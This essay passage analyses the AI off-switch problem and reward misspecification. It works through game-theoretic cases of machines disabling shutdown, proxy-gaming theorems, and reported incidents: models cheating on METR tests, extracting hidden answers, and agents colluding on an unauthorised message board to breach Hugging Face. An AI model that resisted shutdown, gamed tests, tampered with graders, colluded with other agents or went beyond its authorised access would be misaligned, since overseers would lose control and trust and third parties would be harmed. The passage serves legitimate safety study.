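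A rational human lets the trial go ahead if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The machine has to choose before it knows U, so it compares averages, written E[ ]:

- acting is worth E[U]
- switching off is worth 0
- deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]

The value of max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

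Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent chance to the trial being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will allow the trial if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, just as a surgeon has a reason to run a free and reliable test before an operation.

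If the machine is 99 per cent sure that the trial is worth +10, deferring is still better than acting, but by a much smaller margin. Deferring is then worth 9.9 and acting 9.7. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and if it sees any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, it does better by disabling the switch. Ordinary AI agents are like this because they treat their reward function as settled.

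Adding uncertainty makes a machine less useful, because one that has no idea what people want can't do much for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces. They also found that the loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from, as a system choosing among millions of compounds would.

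The game also rests on the assumption, questioned in the reply to Pinker, that the machine already wants what is best for the human and lacks only information. Nothing the con artist in the earlier example could learn from the game would make him more honest.

### When the human makes mistakes

In the drug trial, if the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above 0 until the human is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. A machine that is already confident about what the human wants has reason to defer only if the human makes far fewer mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from Russell's book in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth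 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and in those cases the booking is worth 45 on average.

Now suppose that Alice's answer may mislead, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying, even to herself. With an error rate of *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which drops below 40 once *e* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, Rob would ignore a refusal, since he still expects to gain about 2.8 from booking the hotel after hearing one. He thinks a mistaken refusal is likely enough, and the hotel good enough, to justify the risk.

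Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this problem and thought that ignoring the human would sometimes be right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They give a formula for the case in which the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine)

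Responsiveness is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. The toddler's choices barely depend on how well the car drives, and the car has little uncertainty about what to do, so the result is negative. A superintelligence might come to see adults the same way.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. Such inference helps when the order is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. But it complicates the objection from common sense, because a machine that acts on what it infers people want can also disregard an order to switch off.

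### What the machine knows and what it assumes

A machine with information that humans lack doesn't always give them a veto, even if they are perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can tell which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old version is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new version is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

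If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant then bypasses the switch half the time, even though it shares the human's goals completely. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. The model leaves out repeated interaction, and in this example the human and the assistant can't tell each other what they see. But a superintelligence would come closer than any existing system to observing everything the human does.

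A programming error can remove the incentive altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the human's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, so the human gains 2 or loses 50. One machine in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54. It treats this formula as certain, even though it is uncertain about θ. A safe alternative is worth only 1, so nothing the machine could learn about θ would change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 the human can win at best.

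Carey also tries an override that forces the machine to obey. This works unless the machine can find a course of action that leaves nobody able to press the shutdown button. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably help. A large reward also makes machines that are working properly shut down, while a machine whose reward exactly matches what it would lose could still avoid shutdown for a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

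Neth concludes more broadly from the hotel example that once signals can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it has seen any evidence. Russell wanted to avoid having to write down human preferences correctly, but a correct prior over those preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. Neth also notes that some sensible-looking machines would avoid learning, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case.

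### When the uncertainty runs out

Each answer the human gives makes the machine a little less uncertain about what the human wants, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model this learning with a cook who compares risottos containing different amounts of butter. After 30 comparisons, the machine's estimated ranking of the amounts matches the cook's. The human in their model sometimes chooses badly, as real people do, and they find that in this setting the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

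A machine may resist being switched off even before it has learned what people want. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The AI now doubts that people want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want. Letting people take over might satisfy its objective better than guessing would, but the AI would do better still by preventing the shutdown, finding out what people want and then making it.

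Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. For example, in the drug trial, if the human errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 4.6, whereas disabling the switch, learning the true value of U from another source and then deciding is worth 6.

Russell replied to the essay that the machine would still let people switch it off. It begins with weak beliefs about what people want and becomes certain gradually, and he wants it to give every logically possible human preference some probability. If it does, and if it interprets human behaviour correctly, it should end up certain of the right answer, and an off switch then matters much less. If it gives people's true preferences no probability, or misreads their behaviour, it becomes certain of something false and stops deferring when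 people need the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore limits the off-switch result to a machine whose uncertainty is well founded and whose model of humans is correct.

Astral Codex Ten points out that there is also a practical obstacle, since the way developers train today's models has no obvious place to add uncertainty about human preferences. Russell accepts this only for deep learning, the method behind current language models, and says future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

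### The case for catastrophic resistance

None of these failures shows that a machine would resist shutdown while it was causing a catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines that narrower claim by asking how hard it is to build a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. He argues that the existing arguments that this is hard all need large extra assumptions.

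Thorstad argues against instrumental convergence by again pointing to an agent's other values, and adds that an existential catastrophe would itself thwart many goals. Schlatter and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the problems that remained after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

Thorstad then turns to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. Under conditions that mostly resemble ordinary rules of rational choice, an agent that expects to like the future better if it stays on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that this describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it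 when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an agent a reason to think that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't treat ignoring a request as equivalent to obeying it. Thornley does argue that full alignment is hard, but Thorstad thinks catastrophe would take much more than imperfect obedience.

He is harsher about Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it. If it did, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino one, because it has never seen one. Current models generalise much better than that.

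Thorstad is right that nobody has closed these gaps, but his answer to Thornley also has one, because it relies on the reasoning of the off-switch game and shares its weaknesses. A request to stop gives useful information to an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe by mistake, but an agent that foresees the catastrophe and doesn't mind learns only that people have noticed. An unusually large share of AIs about to destroy humanity would be of this second kind, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is a poor guide to what they would do. Neither side has measured how often training would produce such an agent.

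The likelihood of catastrophic resistance to shutdown also affects how much performance developers should give up for a reliable off switch. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents collect coins on a grid. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button that delays the shutdown. A standard agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral agent picks between the short and the long run at random, even if the long run offers a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss of performance, but Thorstad objects that developers can't tell whether it is worth accepting until they know how likely catastrophic resistance is.

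## A coding agent for a power grid and a theorem about its objective

The instruction to cure cancer as quickly as possible obviously omits other things people want, and a careful designer would try to tell the machine about them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude that nobody could supply enough of this information for a very capable agent in a complex environment.

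In their example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an electricity grid. The company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent makes outages rarer by loosening the thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. Both measures now look excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

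This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A low outage count meant a healthy grid when engineers only watched the count, but once the agent was working to lower it, a low count could also mean that the grid no longer shut down when it should.

A less competent agent would have been safer. If it did nothing, engineers would run the grid as they do now. If it acted at random, it would hardly ever write a code change that anyone accepted, let alone one that caused a blackout. Marklund and colleagues point out that the company can usually fix a fault once it knows about it, for example by penalising edits to the simulator. But there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

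Their argument covers objectives they call consequentialist, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent produced them. The company could instead score the agent's actions, for instance by how closely they match an experienced engineer's. That agent would have little reason to edit the simulator, but it would also do little that engineers don't already know how to do. To get something nobody has thought of, such as a cure for cancer, a designer has to reward the result.

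### What an objective leaves out

The grid's safety margin shrinks because the reward doesn't include it, and shrinking it improves a number that the reward does include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already worked out when trades like this leave people worse off. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them.

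One example of the model is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a score, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

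Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four scores are 5. The designers would like it to stop there. But its objective includes only revenue and engagement, which can still go higher, so it continues until they are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start, although revenue and engagement together have risen from 2 to 14.1.

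Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. The loss isn't always disastrous, and in this example it is small. Unlimited losses require that some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns from each attribute can make the second condition hold. A limited fall could still be fatal if the omitted attribute were food or breathable air and it dropped to zero.

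Neth objected in 2026 that this covers only one kind of faulty objective, because an objective might include everything people care about in a simplified form. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine objectives that include everything people care about but weight it wrongly. They imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. If it values meals too highly, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who dislike them. It gives up satisfaction only when that lets it serve more meals. Cross and colleagues find that such an agent can bring about the worst possible outcome only if the range of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

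In their other examples, the objective is right almost everywhere. The objective of an agent that controls two railway switches matches people's preferences about three of the four possible settings, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Thorstad made a similar complaint about the power-seeking theorem.

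*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more familiar mistake, giving a small reward for something useful only as a means. In its example, the agent's objective is correct except that it gives a means one-twentieth of the reward for the end. The agent can collect that small reward repeatedly by staying where it is, whereas reaching the end brings its reward only once and is followed by a long wait. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never moves on to the end. A grid agent with a small reward for keeping spare parts in stock might likewise never use them for repairs.

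### The terms of the theorem

Marklund and colleagues consider every objective that contains too little information about what the designer wants, whatever it omits or distorts. They use five quantities:

- The true reward, r*, scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer really wants. It is too complex for anyone to write out in full.
- The proxy reward, r̂, is the score that the agent maximises. On the grid, it combines the outage count with the test results.
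- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained agent would leave the grid much as it is, so V₀ is roughly the value of the grid without AI.
- The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward when an agent that knows the environment perfectly maximises an arbitrary reward, one that contains no information about what the designer wants. The standard deviation of the true reward in that case is σ̄.
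- The catastrophe threshold, V†, lies somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Average performance below it counts as catastrophic. The σ̄/2 allows for outcomes with negative scores.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the gap between V̄ and V₀ with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would do everything it could to reach whatever state of the world scored highest, which might look nothing like the world people know.

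The theorem assumes this gap exists but doesn't prove it. Gallow found that an agent with random desires has no general bias towards acquiring resources. If such an agent would do only modest damage, V̄ would be closer to V₀ and the theorem would require much less information. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later called this kind of definition problematic because it relies on facts that aren't obvious about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

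Marklund and colleagues' newer definition compares the agent's performance with two other values. Baseline value is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is what it would be worth if events had nothing to do with human preferences, as if someone had replaced a city in the computer game *Minecraft* with random blocks. In a toy world with 48 by 48 positions, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. An agent that scores 3.9 there has destroyed half of the baseline value. A robot that knocks over a vase also scores below the baseline, but only slightly.

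Neither definition is limited to extinction. A long national blackout could also count as a catastrophe, and the March paper allows V† to equal V₀, in which case any average loss would qualify. The theorem is therefore relevant to whether an objective would omit things people need, but it can't show that everyone would die.

### How much information the objective needs

Theorem 1 sets a minimum for the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, written I(r*; r̂). This is the number of bits that the proxy contains about what the designer wants, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the agent's average performance is at least V†, then:

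I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/attainability) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

A capable agent whose objective contains fewer bits than this will perform catastrophically on average. Having enough bits doesn't guarantee safety, because the formula gives only a minimum.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Bern(*p*) is a biased coin that comes up heads with probability *p*. For coins with probabilities *p* and *q*:

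KL = *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

In the theorem, this is roughly the information needed to improve results in a single situation from what an arbitrary goal would produce to the threshold. It is zero if arbitrary goals already reach the threshold.

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. Even that outcome's attainability may be tiny, because an outcome here is a complete record of the future, including things the agent can't choose, such as the weather and how much electricity people will use.

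Low attainability increases the amount of information the objective needs because the designer has to finish it before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues show this with a simplified case, which we can picture as a billion boxes. Someone sorts all the outcomes into the boxes at random, and the agent will be able to reach only the outcomes in one box. It will choose the one with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which box it will be, so each box's highest-scoring outcome has to be good in a large share of the boxes. At a few bits per box, the objective needs billions of bits in total.

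Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The KL factor is then:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 bits

If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

That amount isn't prohibitive. A film can take up more space on a phone, and language models learn from far more text, much of it about what people like and fear. Collecting the information from human raters would be harder, because each choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. Ten thousand raters making 500 choices each a day would need about 15 months, which is expensive but possible for a large company. The total would change little if arbitrary goals were much more dangerous. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were one in a million, the KL factor would be about 9 bits and the total a little over 1 gigabyte.

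### From gigabytes to terabytes

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the coding agent's designer might need to specify "millions or billions of terabytes" of information. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because it includes all the agent's future prompts, data and logs. The designer would then need a contingency plan with millions or billions of such outcomes, since any one of them will probably turn out to be unattainable.

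But describing an outcome in full can take far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes only about 6.6 bits, however long the descriptions are. It would take a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if the chance that a random outcome is safe were about 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. The larger estimate therefore needs the extra assumption that safe outcomes are this rare.

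A defender could reply that they are, because nearly every random string of data describes a grid that doesn't work, or nothing at all. But the agent can learn how grids work, so the designer has to supply only preferences among physically possible outcomes, and safe outcomes may be much more common among those.

### If people's preferences follow patterns

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give the agent no information about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences aren't like that, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Theorem 2 instead assumes that outcomes fall into groups whose members all have the same true reward, while the rewards of different groups remain independent. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable group.

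The result now depends on how broad the groups are. If a group contains every future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, a capable agent could probably reach some outcome in it, whatever the weather. If the most attainable group has an attainability of one half, the minimum in the worked case falls from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than 5.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalising in this way would solve the problem. They expect that if one outcome in a group of similar outcomes is out of reach, the others usually are too. In the extreme case, a group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the minimum stays in the billions. This is plausible for two futures that differ by one line in a log, but much less so for futures that share only what people care about, because an agent that can't prevent a storm may still be able to keep the power on. The amount of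 information therefore depends on how many separate facts about human preferences matter, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

A further assumption is that the range of outcomes the agent could cause is unrelated to what the designer wants. But engineers install circuit breakers and manual controls to rule out bad outcomes. These would reduce the danger from an ordinary agent, though a superintelligent one might find ways around them.

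### A perfect agent with a fixed objective

The agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Today's developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising an objective. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern development methods produce. But this claim is about the training reward, and the finished model may behave quite differently. They leave open when a frozen model would be safe, and regard this as one of the most important questions for future research.

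They also ask how much it would help to keep updating the objective. In the theorem, the designer specifies it once, before the agent learns about its environment. A real company could correct the agent as it works, and the agent could ask when it is unsure. In the box example, once the agent learns which box it has, the designer needs to describe preferences only for the outcomes in that box, so the minimum falls from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits.

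Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had found a similar benefit in their model when people regularly gave the machine a new objective covering whatever mattered most to them at that moment. This reliably improved their situation for a time if the machine didn't waste resources and changed the world slowly enough for them to react. In the recommendation example, the designers could stop rewarding revenue and engagement when all four scores reached 5. But the machine has to accept the new objective, and in the off-switch models there were several reasons it might not.

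They also considered a machine that leaves unchanged everything its objective doesn't mention. For such a machine, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In practice, it is hard to keep a machine from changing the many things that nobody has listed.

### The Goldilocks theorem

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that don't maximise their proxy reward as hard as they can. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure for which the agent does better on average than V₀, the value without AI. The only condition is that some policies that look equally good to someone with no information are actually better than others.

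Optimisation pressure, written λ, determines how strongly the agent favours policies with a high proxy reward. At λ = 0, it chooses at random among the policies that look equally good beforehand. The agent gives each policy a weight proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward), so as λ rises it becomes more likely to choose the highest-scoring policies.

Suppose the grid agent has 1,000 policies to choose from. Of these, 500 make useful repairs, each with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. Another 499 achieve nothing, each with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. The last one loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

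| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.96 | −0.96 |

A little pressure helps because it makes useful repairs more likely, but too much leads the agent to choose the edited simulator almost every time. The company can measure only the proxy reward, which improves at every step, so it gets no sign that it has applied too much pressure.

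Cross and colleagues recommend another way to limit optimisation, a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions. If the grid agent picked from the top tenth of its policies, it would choose the edited simulator one time in a hundred and a useful repair otherwise. Its average true reward would be 0.58, better than at any λ in the table, but one catastrophic choice in a hundred may still be far too many for a power grid.

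The true reward may also fall suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four environments. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as the models became larger. A developer who planned to stop at the first sign of trouble might therefore get little warning.

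The Goldilocks theorem supports limits on how hard a system pursues an objective that people know is incomplete. Developers already set such limits when they stop training early or keep a model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version. But the theorem doesn't show how much optimization is too much. Its proof shows only that, when the proxy is the true reward plus random noise, the first small increase in λ helps. Real objectives often have systematic faults, as when an outage count always rewards looser thresholds.

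The theorem is also a poor guide to whether governments should slow AI research as a whole. Its λ describes how hard one agent pursues one proxy, not how much computing power exists or how fast the field advances. During a pause, the utility company could still push an existing agent harder to reduce outages. A pause that also stopped work on learning human preferences would delay a possible remedy. But if developers build much more capable agents before they find better ways to specify or update objectives, the theorem gives them a reason to limit those agents. Marklund and colleagues count such limits as a real drawback because they reduce the good an agent can do.

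## What trained systems have done with narrow tasks

The utility company's coding agent is imaginary, but trained systems have exploited gaps in their objectives for years, as Marklund and colleagues' theorem would suggest. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known early example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the course quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

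The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

If the course has 60 targets and takes three minutes, an agent that circles the lagoon every seven and a half seconds, hitting three targets per lap, hits 72 in the same time. DeepMind (2020) describes the fault as a reward given along the way that changed which behaviour was best. This is the same mistake as rewarding an agent for a step towards the goal that it can keep repeating.

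The objective was therefore misspecified, and the agent followed it correctly. It had learned from points alone, so it had no information that people cared about finishing. Nobody was harmed, and anyone could have ended the episode by closing the game. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but warned that imperfect proxies sometimes lead to dangerous actions.

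They suggested showing the agent how people play, giving it a little human feedback, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They also noted that the last approach might fail, because an agent that had learned from many games that driving off the road carries little penalty might do it where the stakes are higher.

### Language models that cheat on tests

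According to Thorstad, most known cases of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, and the boat is one of these. Language models are trained far more broadly but still take shortcuts. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has collected examples from organisations that test these models. Some models modified the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an answer that the evaluators were using to check the models' work. Others looked up the answers to benchmark questions online.

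In June 2026 this habit made one model very hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

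The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluators exclude those eight tasks. Tasks of this length could therefore be beyond the horizon, within it or exactly on it.

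METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow development once systems reach a certain level of ability.

The instructions in these tasks were often better than the boat's. METR's definition of cheating includes using a strategy that the task disallows, so in those cases the model had information about what people wanted, but the automatic tests didn't fully check for it. The only harm was to the measurement. METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents elsewhere, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

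METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI noticed and reported this, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But METR would be more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and evaluators would need access to a company's internal systems to find out which.

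### From cheating in training to cheating elsewhere

Shortcuts on coding tests matter much more if the habit spreads to other tasks, and an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that it can. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes, which let it collect the reward without doing what the task required. After being repeatedly rewarded for using them, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

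Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about tumours couldn't provide this kind of evidence. He expects good behaviour to carry over to new situations, but in this experiment bad behaviour carried over. Because Anthropic chose tasks it knew had loopholes, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often ordinary training would cause it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something closer to the ordinary case, in a training run that contributed to one of the company's internal research models. During the run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of its tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, wondered in writing whether copying the original was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the original into its submission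 and received a high reward.

Developers can read remarks like this because current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Nobody had a comparable record for the boat, though a chain of thought may not reveal everything that influences a model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents based mainly on that internal model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known security flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer, called a flag. The instructions said that the agent could use only that flaw and would fail if it got the flag another way.

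OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began sharing an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

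Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information.

Most of the harm was to companies. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and reached private repositories and credentials. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identifies as solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The agents also took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and later of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect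 on its customers' data.

### Why they attacked

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* explains that the August reports changed early accounts, which had suggested that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate.

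Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other models taking the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. To check the motive, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of the agents gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
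|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, so the ranking of these motives is more reliable than the exact numbers. OpenAI likewise calls cheating a primary driver of the incident and says the agents often reasoned about how to pass the grader. But OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found the flag, and the agents gained nothing on the test from attacking Hugging Face.

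This resembles Bostrom's machine that has made its 32 paperclips and keeps checking them. Each agent's task had an upper limit, since there was only one flag to find, and most of them already had it. Doubt about whether it would count led them to spend days gaining access to other people's systems. But Bostrom's machine keeps trying to remove the last bit of uncertainty, whereas these agents had a specific and fairly reasonable doubt that turned out to be mistaken. If they had been told how OpenAI would score them, they could have submitted the flag and stopped. The task's natural stopping point was not enough to contain them, but that doesn't show that they would have gone on without limit.

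The agents' behaviour also fits part of Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. No one had instructed them to acquire resources, so this is one of the clearest real examples of step 4, although they sought computer access rather than anything people need to live.

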